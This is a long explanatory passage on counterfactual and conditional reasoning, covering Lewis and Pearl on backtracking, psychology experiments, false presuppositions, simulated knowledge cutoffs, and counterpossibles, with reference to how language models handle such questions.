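The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (2008) gives a grimmer example in *Counterfactuals*. Her car breaks down on the way to the airport and she misses her flight. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught the plane, she would be halfway to Paris by now. The mechanic, who has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, replies that she would be dead. The mechanic is right, provided that the crash was a rare chance event and her presence on board would have made no difference to it.

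Nobody could reasonably have told her that morning, "If you catch that plane, you will be killed." The right answer to a counterfactual can therefore differ from the best prediction anyone could have made beforehand. Edgington thinks we use hindsight this way because it helps us find out what happened. A friend who has heard about the crash and then sees her in the street can reason that she must have missed the plane, since she would be dead if she had caught it.

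### Jim, Jack and yesterday's quarrel

Lewis discusses an example from P. B. Downing in which it can seem right to change the causes of the supposed event, although the discussion so far suggests that we should always keep them. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help him.

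Each argument is persuasive while we follow it. In the first, we keep the quarrel and suppose that Jim set aside his usual pride this once, while in the second we keep his pride and suppose there was no quarrel. Similarly, we get 52 by supposing that the shop departed from its usual practice, and 47 by supposing that the weather was different.

Lewis accepted that the second argument can be correct in a suitable conversation. But he thought that we normally resolve a counterfactual's vagueness by keeping the past as it was. On this standard reading, Jim has somehow overcome his pride and asked despite the quarrel. Lewis gave several reasons for treating this reading as the default.

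When we reason about a supposition, we normally use what we know about the past without hesitation. Someone might think, "If I were acting otherwise just now, I would revenge a wrong done to me last year." It would be absurd to reply that the wrong might then never have happened. We are much more careful about using what we know of the future, because the supposition might change the future.

Claims about how the past would have been different are also rarely clear. Lewis used his own typing as an example. If he had been typing different words, different words would have been on the page the next day. One could invent some way the day before would have been different, but Lewis doubted that any such answer would be clearly true.

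He also noticed that backtracking doesn't last. After accepting that there would have been no quarrel, we might go on to consider whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask for help. We would probably say he doesn't, because Jack would refuse anyway. By then we are assuming the quarrel again without having decided to.

The last reason comes from Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation, in which, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If that analysis allowed backtracking counterfactuals, Jim's asking for help today could count as a cause of peace yesterday. Keeping the past fixed avoids this, and Lewis thought it also explained why we think of the past as settled and the future as open.

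Even the standard reading needs a small exception. Suppose a match was lying a foot from the striking surface until the moment we imagine someone striking it. If the entire past stayed the same, the match would have to cross that distance instantly. Lewis therefore allowed a short transition period in which events begin to depart from their actual course. A hypothetical about advertisements needs a similar period, since somebody has to order them before they can appear, but the shop can do that without the weather having been any different.

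### Backtracking with equations

Pearl's three steps rule out backtracking. Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer what they describe as the first general formal account of backtracking within causal models. They keep all the equations and let the background variables take new values, whereas an intervention keeps the background variables fixed and changes an equation.

In their example, X depends only on a background factor, and the other two equations are Y := X + U₁ and Z := X + Y + U₂. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, from which it follows that U₁ = 1 and U₂ = −1. What if Y had been 3? An intervention leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we backtrack, the equation for Y has to remain true, so X and U₁ must now add up to 3. There are endless ways to arrange this, including the following:

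- Raise U₁ to 2 and keep X at 1. Then Z = 3, the same as with the intervention.
- Raise X to 2 and keep U₁ at 1. Then Z = 4.
- Raise both to 1.5. Then Z = 3.5.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among them by adding a *backtracking conditional*, which gives the probability of every alternative set of background values for each actual set. Alternatives closer to the actual values usually get higher probabilities. The procedure again has three steps. It first updates the probabilities of actual and alternative values together, using what happened and the supposition. It then sums over the actual values, which leaves probabilities for the alternatives alone. Finally, it runs the unchanged equations on those alternatives.

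Suppose the probabilities follow bell curves centred on the actual values, and let r be the variance allowed to X divided by the variance allowed to U₁. The expected value of Z is then 3 + r/(1 + r). If the variances are equal, r is 1 and the expected value is 3.5. It is close to 3 if X can vary much less than U₁, and close to 4 if X can vary much more.

Choosing r requires a judgement about closeness that the equations don't settle, so the old problem of similarity returns in a precise form. The shop is a simple case because, under its rule, only a cold week could have led to advertising. If the manager sometimes advertised in warm weeks on a whim, backtracking could lead to either a whim and 52 or a cold week and 47, and we would have to decide which departure was smaller or more likely.

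Backtracking can also fail to give any answer. If the owner asks, "What if we had advertised in that same warm week?", no values of the background variables fit this scenario, because the equations rule out advertising in warm weather. An intervention still gives an answer.

Another result in the same paper shows why backtracking is a poor guide to action. Suppose X causes Y in one model, Y causes X in a second, and a common cause produces both in a third. If X and Y always have the same value, all three models give exactly the same backtracking counterfactuals. For example, if a barometer's needle had pointed to "fair" before a storm, there would probably have been no storm, because the air pressure would have been higher. But nobody can prevent a storm by holding the needle at "fair". Someone deciding what to do needs to know what the action itself would cause, and only the intervention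 shows that.

Backtracking is more useful when someone wants to know how a different outcome could have come about. An engineer may ask what would have had to be different for a machine to keep running. Someone refused a bank loan may want to understand the decision rather than change it. If they want to change it, and the bank advises earning $5,000 more a year, the prediction has to include how the higher income would affect savings and anything else it influences. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think interventions are right for that kind of advice, and that backtracking deserves attention when the aim is to understand, diagnose or contest a decision.

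The philosopher Julian Reiss has argued that "counterfactuals in history are backtracking", since historians don't suppose that an event came about by miracle. They look for earlier conditions that were likely enough at the time and could have led to it. The question about smartphones also calls for backtracking, because whatever kept people from adopting them would have had its own effects on laptops and tablets. An intervention that simply set the number of smartphones to nearly zero would leave out these effects.

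### What people do

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people reason by intervention or by backtracking. Many of the experiments share the structure of a story about a firing squad. In one version, Anne gives a signal, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Either shot would have killed him, and both men always shoot when Anne signals. If Bob had not shot, would Dan have survived? If we intervene on Bob alone, Anne still signals, Chuck still shoots and Dan dies. If we backtrack, we infer from Bob not shooting that Anne gave no signal, so Chuck doesn't shoot either and Dan survives.

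In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) gave students at the University of Texas an abstract version in which A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D definitely occurred. Asked what would have happened if B had not occurred, 80% answered that D would still have occurred and 79% that A would have. Both answers match an intervention on B. Other students (238 took part in all) read the same structure with "if A then B" in place of "A causes B", and the figures fell to 57% and 36%. People seem more likely to hold an event's causes fixed when they understand the connection as causal than when it might be only a logical rule.

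Sloman and Lagnado also told 78 students at Brown University about a rocketship in which component A causes component B to operate. When asked whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", 68% said yes. When the wording was "were prevented from operating", 89% did. Nearly a third of the first group therefore didn't give the answer that an intervention predicts. Their answer is reasonable, because the question didn't say why B was not operating, and one possible reason is that A had stopped. The two psychologists expanded this work into a 2005 article, *Do We "Do"?*, named after do(·), Pearl's symbol for an intervention.

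Later experiments found much more backtracking. *Two Causal Theories of Counterfactual Conditionals* (Rips, 2010) compared Pearl's approach with the philosopher Eric Hiddleston's theory, which keeps the causal laws and changes the causes as little as those laws allow. In three experiments, neither theory correctly predicted people's answers about the causes of a supposed event. Their answers varied with how common those causes were, whether one cause was enough or several had to combine, and whether a cause always or only usually produced its effect.

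Rips and Brian Edwards then asked about devices with the same structure as the firing squad. Asked what would have happened if a component "had not operated", almost everyone who considered a fully reliable device backtracked. People backtracked less when the wording was "had failed", which suggests a fault in that component alone. They also backtracked less when the links between components worked only most of the time, presumably because the component could then have stopped without anything else going wrong.

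Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Back on track*, noticed that these studies had asked their questions in different orders. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about the final effect first and the original cause second. Rips and Edwards had let participants choose the order, and they mostly started with the cause. Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards study online with 40 people and got very similar results. For one reliable device, 24 of the 40 gave the full backtracking pattern and 8 gave the pattern expected under an intervention.

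They then fixed the order for 320 new participants, each of whom considered a single device.

| Order of questions | Full backtracking pattern | Full intervention pattern | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (160 people) | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| Effect first (160 people) | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Asking about the cause first more than doubled the number of people who backtracked, although the device and the supposition were the same. Neither theory predicts any effect of order.

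About half the participants in each group fitted neither pattern. Gerstenberg and colleagues think that people work out only the part of the device they have just been asked about. A person who starts with the final effect may reason that the second component would still have produced it. When later asked about the original cause, that person can't explain why the first component didn't operate if the cause did, or why the second component operated if the cause didn't. Many people then gave uncertain answers about the cause. The study used abstract devices and volunteers recruited online, so the exact proportions may not carry over to everyday questions. But the results make it hard to believe that people imagine one complete alternative world and take all their answers from it.

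Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed another theory. As von Kügelgen and colleagues describe it, each background factor keeps its actual value with probability *s*, and otherwise takes a new value at random from its usual range. If we apply this to the shop and set advertising by intervention, expected sales are 32.5 + 19.5*s*. The answer is 52 when everything about the actual week stays (*s* = 1) and 32.5 when the actual week has no influence (*s* = 0). A person who answers 45 may be keeping only some of what was special about the week.

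### Two switches

An intervention requires knowing which variable to set and to what value. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2017), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, found that people treat some suppositions as not specifying this. They asked online participants to imagine a long hallway with a light in the middle and a switch at each end. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down, and off otherwise. At the moment, both switches are up and the light is on.

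Each participant judged whether a sentence about the light was true. About two thirds agreed that the light would be off if switch A was down, and a similar share agreed that it would be off if switch A *or* switch B was down. But fewer than a quarter agreed that it would be off if switch A and switch B were *not both up*, which is logically equivalent to A or B being down, because each switch is either up or down.

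This is a problem for the rule of changing as little as possible. The smallest change that stops both switches from being up is to flip one of them, and flipping either one turns the light off. If people followed that rule, they should have accepted the last sentence as readily as the others. Apparently they also considered flipping both switches, which leaves the light on.

Ciardelli and colleagues propose dividing the facts into a background, which stays fixed, and a foreground, which can vary freely with no preference for small changes. If we suppose that switch A is down, only A's position is in the foreground, so B stays up. "A or B is down" raises two possibilities, which people consider one at a time, leaving the other switch up. "Not both up" puts the positions of both switches in the foreground together, so neither is held fixed.

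Lassiter argues in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* that this account makes some wrong predictions of its own, and traces them to a more general problem, which is that suppositions often don't contain enough information to pick out one intervention. Ordinary questions have this problem too. "What if we hadn't both advertised and cut prices?" could mean that the shop did only one of these things, or neither. A good answer would cover each case or ask which one the user means.

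### Is there one correct answer?

People backtrack more when someone has just asked about the causes of the supposed event, when those causes reliably produce it, and when the wording doesn't suggest a local fault or outside interference. Some researchers have suggested that people also backtrack when doing so would make the speaker's claim true, which fits Lewis's view that listeners charitably adjust to what a speaker seems to mean. The philosopher James Woodward regards backtracking and non-backtracking counterfactuals as "just different, with different truth conditions", so it would be wrong to treat all backtracking as sloppy reasoning.

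So the shop owner's question has two defensible answers. In most conversations 52 is the better one, because an owner who asks "What if we had advertised?" probably wants to know whether advertising would have paid. Edgington agrees with Lewis that this kind of reading is the default, but allows that context can override it. But 47 would be correct if the owner were trying to picture the sort of week in which the shop advertises, with the week's other luck unchanged. A test that accepts only interventions, such as the one in *CoBe* by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, would mark 47 wrong.

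A model shouldn't combine the two. Suppose the owner first asks why the shop would have advertised, and the model replies that the week would have been cold. If the owner then asks about sales, the answer consistent with that reply is 47. An answer of 52 would include the extra sales from warm weather in a week the model had just described as cold.

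## How can a model tell what kind of supposition is meant?

When the shop owner asks "What if we had advertised?", the wording suggests that the shop didn't advertise and that the owner is imagining a week in which it did. Other questions that begin with "if" are about what actually happened. The standard illustration is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) credits to the philosopher Ernest Adams.

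One is "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy will accept. The other is "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which is much more doubtful, because it implies that another killer was ready to act. Both sentences suppose that Oswald was not the killer, but with "didn't" we hold fixed that someone killed Kennedy, while with "hadn't" we hold fixed that there was no second gunman, so Kennedy lives. A model that confused the two might tell someone who doubts the official verdict that Kennedy survived, or give a novelist who wants a second Kennedy term a mystery gunman instead.

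### Revising and updating

In the Ramsey test, we add a supposition to our beliefs and check what follows. Ramsey intended it for a narrower purpose than Stalnaker later did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes a passage in which Ramsey imagined two people arguing about "If p, then q?" when both are in doubt about p. If either is instead certain that p is false, the question means nothing to that person except "as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypothesis". Someone who is unsure who shot Kennedy can use the test as Ramsey described it. Someone who asks about Paris being in Italy already knows that it isn't, and has to accommodate the supposition in some other way.

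Computer scientists found a similar difference when studying how to change a database. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) uses *revision* for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and *update* for recording a change in the world. Changing Joe's salary in his employer's database is an update if he got a 5% pay rise, but a revision if somebody had typed the salary in wrongly.

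The same new sentence can lead to different conclusions depending on whether you revise your beliefs or update them. Suppose you know that the lights in two rooms are either both on or both off, and a photograph shows that the light in room B is on. You revise your beliefs and conclude that the light in room A is on too. Now suppose there is no photograph, but you see someone go into room B and make sure the light is on. You update your beliefs and learn nothing about room A, because both lights may have been off until then. Revision discards the situations that conflict with the new information. An update keeps every situation you thought possible and changes each one just enough to make the new sentence true, much as Stalnaker and Lewis look for the closest world.

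"If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy" calls for a revision, in which we suppose we are wrong about what happened. Since we have better evidence that someone killed Kennedy than that Oswald did, we keep the belief that someone did. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy" calls for something like an update, in which we take the world as we believe it to be, change what Oswald did and work out the rest. It isn't exactly an update, because Katsuno and Mendelzon had real changes in mind, such as those a robot makes. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, also argue that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

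A formal version of the Ramsey test uses revision. If K is everything a person believes, and K\*A is what they believe after revising K to include A, then:

The person accepts "if A, then B" if and only if B is in K\*A.

Under the Ramsey test, we accept "if A, then B" when supposing A would lead us to believe B. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that this causes trouble if conditionals are themselves ordinary beliefs. Suppose that the butler, the cook or the gardener committed a murder alone. One detective has learned only that it was the butler or the cook, and so believes that if it wasn't the butler, it was the cook. Another has learned only that it was the butler or the gardener, and so believes that if it wasn't the butler, it was the gardener. A third knows it was the butler, which implies everything the other two have learned. If learning something compatible with our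 beliefs never makes us drop any of them, the third detective must hold both of the others' conditionals. Supposing that the butler is innocent then leads to a contradiction, because the detective must believe both that the cook did it alone and that the gardener did.

Philosophers disagree about how to respond. Some deny that conditionals are beliefs at all, some restrict the test, and others say that conditionals call for updates rather than revisions. But the example suggests that "If the butler didn't do it, who did?" has no answer until we know whose evidence to use. A model has to decide whether to rely on the evidence the user has described or on everything it has learned about the case. The answer to "If the butler hadn't done it, would someone else have?" depends instead on what the cook and the gardener were planning.

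### Cues in the prompt

English partly marks the difference with the verb. The *indicative* "if Paris is in Italy" leaves open whether it is, whereas the *subjunctive* "if Paris were in Italy" usually signals that the speaker thinks it isn't. But many languages, including Chinese and Vietnamese, often don't mark this difference in their grammar, as *A logical theory for conditional weak ontic necessity based on context update* (2022) points out. English speakers don't always mark it either. "What if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy?" could introduce a book about a conspiracy or a novel in which Kennedy lives.

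Tense sometimes helps. "What if we advertise next week?" is easier to interpret than a question about last week, because nothing that has already happened contradicts it. But a change of tense and mood needn't change what the speaker means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone warns, "If you go in you will get hurt." The listener stays outside, the roof collapses, and the speaker says, "if you had gone in you would have got hurt. I told you so." The second sentence seems to repeat the warning, so some philosophers put "will" and "would" conditionals in the same class.

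The words that introduce the supposition are another cue. A user who writes "Assume an interest rate of 7% and work out my mortgage payments" wants the model to put 7% into the calculation and leave everything else alone. A user who asks "What if interest rates rose to 7%?" is inviting the model to consider whether house prices would fall. This is only a tendency, since an economist might write "assume that rates rise to 7%" and want to hear about house prices too.

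A stated purpose is usually more informative than any of these. In an example from Raghavan and colleagues, a surgeon sees a clear fracture on a patient's scan and schedules an operation. The researchers asked models to rewrite the text to show what would have happened had he recommended physiotherapy instead. Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced, wrote that the bone was intact. That would be a good answer to "If he recommended physiotherapy, what did the scan show?" But the researchers wanted a case study for teaching medical staff to report mistakes, so the fracture had to stay. The request used "would have" but didn't mention this purpose. Mentioning it would have left little doubt about which facts to keep.

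Several older studies tested how well models understand conditional language. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) used sentences such as "If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them", which implies that the pets are not vegetarians. Of the models tested, only GPT-3 seemed to make much use of the counterfactual wording. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) found that models also struggled with passages containing hypothetical statements.

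*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested whether 29 models could judge if one statement follows from others, and all of them made some basic mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 25 models, a GPT-4 Turbo model judged 98.5% of the simple inferences correctly, Claude 3 Opus 82.9%, and the largest Llama 2 model 55.2%, barely better than guessing. Asking the models to reason step by step raised most of these scores, including a 14-point gain for Claude 3 Opus.

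Most models correctly answered that "if the match is struck, it will light" does not imply "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". They did worse on a puzzle by the philosopher Vann McGee. Three basketball teams remain in a tournament. The Lakers are far ahead, the Warriors are second and the Celtics have little chance. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. The Warriors probably won't win. It doesn't follow that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will, because if the Lakers don't win, the Warriors probably will. The models that did best on the other inferences all got this wrong when they answered directly, and most still often did after reasoning step by step.

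The mistake is to hold fixed that the Warriors are unlikely to win. That was true only because the Lakers were so far ahead, so we can't keep assuming it once we suppose that the Lakers lose. But Holliday and colleagues list only indicative examples, so we can learn little from these results about how models handle "would have". All the models tested are also several generations old.

### Suppositions and mistakes

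A traveller who asks "If Paris were in Italy, would its restaurants serve dinner later?" wants the model to accept something false for the sake of the answer. If the traveller instead asks "Since Paris is in Italy, can I practise my Italian there?", the model should correct the mistake. In the second question, Paris being in Italy is a *presupposition*, something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it.

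A listener who goes along with a presupposition *accommodates* it. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that people do this more readily when the presupposition is plausible. If an acquaintance says, "I have to take my dog to the vet", you will probably accept that they have a dog, but you might hesitate if they say "my penguin" instead. The study tested models on blatantly false presuppositions about politics, which the models struggled to reject.

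One question can contain both kinds of falsehood. "If Paris were in Italy, would the Eiffel Tower still be the world's tallest structure?" supposes that Paris is in Italy, but the word "still" presupposes that the tower is the tallest structure now, which hasn't been true since 1930. A good answer accepts the supposition about Paris but corrects the claim about the tower, because accepting one false statement for the sake of the hypothetical doesn't commit the model to the others.

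Models still often accept false presuppositions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each turned into five queries ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. In tests from December 2025, models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and turning its reasoning on raised its accuracy on false claims only from 68.6% to 73.7%. When users demanded an article, the failure rate ranged from 37% to 70% across models.

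The requests for articles are ambiguous, because someone who asks for an essay defending a false claim may be preparing for a debate. That would excuse a one-sided essay, but not invented evidence. The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims, and found fabricated evidence in about 12% of them, nearly all in response to requests for articles or reports.

Teaching models to be more suspicious can lead them to reject true presuppositions. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that detection methods that caught more false presuppositions also tended to reject more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash used web search to check presuppositions about cancer, it identified 96 of 100 false ones but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones.

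They also looked at 100 real questions that users had put to chatbots and judged that about 13% contained a false presupposition. They used this share to estimate how well each method would do in practice:

expected score = 0.13 × (score on questions with a false presupposition) + 0.87 × (score on other questions)

Scores run from 1 to 5. A method that tends to doubt presuppositions, scoring 5 on questions with false ones and 3 on the rest, would average 3.26. A method that tends to accept them, scoring 2 on questions with false ones and 5 on the rest, would average 4.61. In the actual results, asking the model the question directly gave the best expected score. False presuppositions may well be more common in fields such as medicine, where people know less about the subject, and an uncorrected mistake there can do more harm.

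Neither study tested how models respond to hypotheticals, but a model trained to look for false statements might start correcting users who know that Paris is in France and are only supposing otherwise. Counting how many falsehoods a model corrects would not reveal this problem, so a fair test would include the same false statement both as a supposition and as a presupposition.

### Answering as if it were 2015

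When a user asks a model to set aside part of what it knows, as in "Answer as if it were 2015," the user may want the facts as they stood in 2015 or only what people knew at the time. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in September 2015 but didn't announce the detection until February 2016. If a user sets the date to December 2015 and asks whether anyone has detected gravitational waves, the answer based on the facts is yes, but a well-informed member of the public would have said no.

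Researchers have mainly studied the second reading, because they want to test models' forecasts on past events without hindsight. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instructed models to behave as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. On direct questions, such as who was US president in 2022, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 gave the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. When asked to define words that have since gained new meanings, such as "TikTok" in 2010, the models succeeded about 70% of the time.

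They succeeded only about 19.2% of the time when the later event was a cause of the answer rather than the subject of the question. For example, if a model's knowledge ended in 2018, it should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, as planned. Covid-19 delayed the Games until 2021, so the model has to set aside the pandemic even though the question doesn't mention it. The Eiffel Tower question is difficult for a similar reason.

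Models trained to reason did much better on these causal questions. The table gives results for one of the two prompts that Gao and colleagues used.

| Model | Direct facts | Causally related facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 15.2% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 72.3% |

The figures depend heavily on which questions are used. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only the questions that all the tested models answered correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o's success rate on the causal questions was 56.7%. It rose to 77.2% when the model was told to first state in one short sentence that its knowledge ended on the given date. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 28.6%. Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning brings up the events the model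 should ignore.

A model can also use hindsight without mentioning it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some outcomes came before the models' training data ended and others came after. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If the models had done so, they should have forecast both groups of outcomes about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

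The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data stopped before these events, while DeepSeek-V3.2's extended to around the end of that year. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good at forecasting events in neither model's training data.

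Reasoning models had a larger gap than the others here, even though nearly 99% of their written reasoning did not refer to anything after the cutoff. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. In the Olympics question, reasoning can help a model notice that the pandemic matters and choose the other date. In a forecast, a model can reason entirely from facts before 2023 and still give a probability that is more accurate than those facts support. A user who asks for a 2015 view of some later event therefore has reason to be wary of a forecast that turns out to be right, even if the explanation mentions nothing after 2015.

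### What stays true about the conversation

A supposition changes the world the user is asking about, but not the conversation itself. Someone who asks in English what the world would be like if English had never existed still wants an answer in English. If a user sets a discussion in 2015 and then asks how many days are left until their flight, the model should count from today's date.

The user's circumstances stay the same too. A patient with a penicillin allergy might ask what a doctor would prescribe if they weren't allergic, and then ask, "So what can I take tonight?" The second question is about the real patient, and recommending penicillin could be dangerous. Treating a supposition as true after the hypothetical has ended is called *leakage*. The word "tonight" is a good clue that the hypothetical has ended, but users don't always give a clue.

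An answer also has the same effects whether or not the question was hypothetical. Instructions for making a poison work just as well if a character in a story recites them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, so a model isn't lying when it plays a role the user has set up. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenage users to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The limits in these principles apply even when a user frames a request as fictional or hypothetical.

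## What stays true when the supposition breaks a law or sets up a fiction?

Paris could have been in Italy if European history had gone differently, and the shop could have advertised in a warm week. But keeping every fact that doesn't depend on the supposition helps less when a user suspends a law of nature, supposes something that could never have been true, or asks for a story with dragons in it. Almost everything depends on the laws of nature, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

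### Doubling gravity

"What if gravity were twice as strong?" has at least two readings. The user could mean doubling G, the constant for the strength of gravity throughout the universe, which would change a law of nature and affect every star and planet. Or the user could mean doubling only g, the acceleration of a falling object at the Earth's surface (about 9.8 metres per second squared), which would change only what happens near the ground.

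If the gravitational constant, G, had always been twice as large, humans would probably not exist. In simple models, a star's brightness rises with between the fourth and seventh power of G. A star with the Sun's mass would be 16 to 128 times as bright and would use up its hydrogen within about 600 million years instead of 10 billion. Animals took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth.

If G doubled tonight instead, the history of life would stay as it was, but the Earth would be moving too slowly to stay in its present orbit. It would fall inwards and, in about ten weeks, pass the Sun at a third of its current distance, roughly as close as Mercury gets.

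A video game designer who wants to know how high a character should jump needs neither of these answers. The designer wants g to double while the Sun, the Earth's orbit and the human body stay the same. This version needn't break a law, since a planet as wide as the Earth with twice its mass would have twice the surface gravity.

Even then, some facts have to change with g. Suppose a jumper pushes off with an average force of two and a half times her weight over a distance of 20 cm, and rises 30 cm. With g doubled, she would rise 15 cm if we hold her take-off speed fixed, but only 5 cm if we hold the force of her push fixed. The lower figure is more realistic, because her take-off speed depends on how heavy she is. The air would also be heavier, and so about twice as dense at ground level. In today's air, a bird of twice the weight would have to fly about 41% faster to stay up. In the denser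 air it could fly at its usual speed, with twice the effort. A novelist who wants believable wildlife has to take this into account, though the game designer can ignore it.

The user's purpose determines how far a model should follow the consequences. An astronomy student who asks about doubled gravity wants to hear about the stars. Lewis's order of priorities would favour doubling only surface gravity, whoever asks, because it ranks widespread breaches of law as the worst kind of departure, but the student is asking about such a breach. If a user gives no purpose, a model could reasonably describe everyday life with doubled surface gravity, say that it has chosen this reading, and add that stars would be very different if the law itself had changed.

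When people suspend one law, they seem to keep using the others. *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics* points out that Superman can leap over a tall building, but it takes him more effort than leaping over an ant-hill. In its experiments, people judged that a wizard would need more effort to conjure up a frog than to levitate one a foot off the ground. Both spells would break the laws of physics, but people still compared them using their everyday sense of what is physically difficult.

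### If whales were fish

In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson compares the claim that if whales were fish, they would behave differently with the claim that if whales were fish, they would behave just as they do now. On the definitions of Stalnaker and Lewis, both claims are true, though they seem incompatible, because whales are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*, and the orthodox view is that all counterpossibles are true.

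Williamson defends this view with a short argument:

1. Whether "if A, then C" is true should depend only on whether C holds in the possible worlds where A holds.
2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds. Nothing is left to distinguish one conclusion from another, so all conditionals that begin with an impossible A are true or all are false.
3. "If A, then A" is surely true, so they are all true.

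He compares them to "every unicorn is a fish". Logicians count this sentence as true because there is no unicorn that isn't a fish. It sounds wrong at first, but people can learn to accept it.

The main evidence against the orthodox view is that many counterpossibles seem plainly false. The best-known example, from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, is about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It seems false that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. On the orthodox view, this conditional is true, and so is the one that says they would not have cared.

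Williamson thinks a mental shortcut misleads us here. Once we accept "if A, then C", we reject "if A, then not C". So if we decide, much as in the Ramsey test, that the children would not have cared, we reject the claim that they would have. The shortcut works whenever A is possible, which it usually is in practice, so we apply it without checking.

The shortcut's failure is easier to see in arithmetic. If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too. Since 288 is a multiple of 3, the difference between 288 and 289, which is 1, would also be a multiple of 3, and so would every whole number. Most people would instead say that 290 would not be divisible by 3, because two neighbouring numbers can't both be multiples of 3. Williamson describes such cases as a race between two contradictory conclusions, in which we accept whichever we reach first and stop looking.

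Mathematicians do draw consequences from impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they can suppose that p is the largest, multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to p, and add 1. No prime up to p divides the result, so it would have to be prime. But it is also larger than p, so it could not be prime. They accept that both conclusions follow from the supposition and infer that it is impossible. Williamson regards proofs like this as the best evidence for the orthodox view.

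### Worlds where the impossible happens

The main alternative adds *impossible worlds* to the possible ones. In Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno's version, an impossible world is a set of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. One such world might contain "Hobbes squared the circle" and all the ordinary facts about South America. An impossible world counts as closer if it contradicts fewer of the background facts held fixed in the conversation. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the relevant conclusions that a speaker could reach by reasoning alone. It is then false that the children would have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle, because supposing that he did gives us no reason to change any facts about them.

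Williamson doubts that counting sentences can measure closeness when both worlds contain infinitely many. His more serious objection is that Brogaard and Salerno can make some counterpossibles false only by using worlds where some consequences of an impossible supposition fail, but proofs by contradiction rely on those consequences. They reject one of his arithmetical arguments because it doesn't show what the *closest* impossible world is like. He replies that the same complaint would apply to the proof that there is no largest prime, and that no mathematician has ever discussed which impossible worlds are closest as part of a proof.

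A defender of impossible worlds can answer that context decides whether the rules of arithmetic stay fixed. Williamson is unconvinced, because the proof about primes is compelling even to someone who has just been told that its supposition is impossible.

This dispute over which sentences are true matters less for deciding what to tell a user. Williamson thinks it is true that Hobbes would have become Lord Chancellor if he had squared the circle, but he agrees that saying so in a discussion of seventeenth-century politics would mislead listeners, who would assume that the speaker knew of some political connection. He also accepts that it is reasonable to say "If whales were fish, they would behave quite differently" when explaining how we know that they aren't. A supporter of either theory can therefore give an ordinary answer about gills to a biology teacher who asks what whales would be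 like if they were fish.

### What if 2 + 2 were 5?

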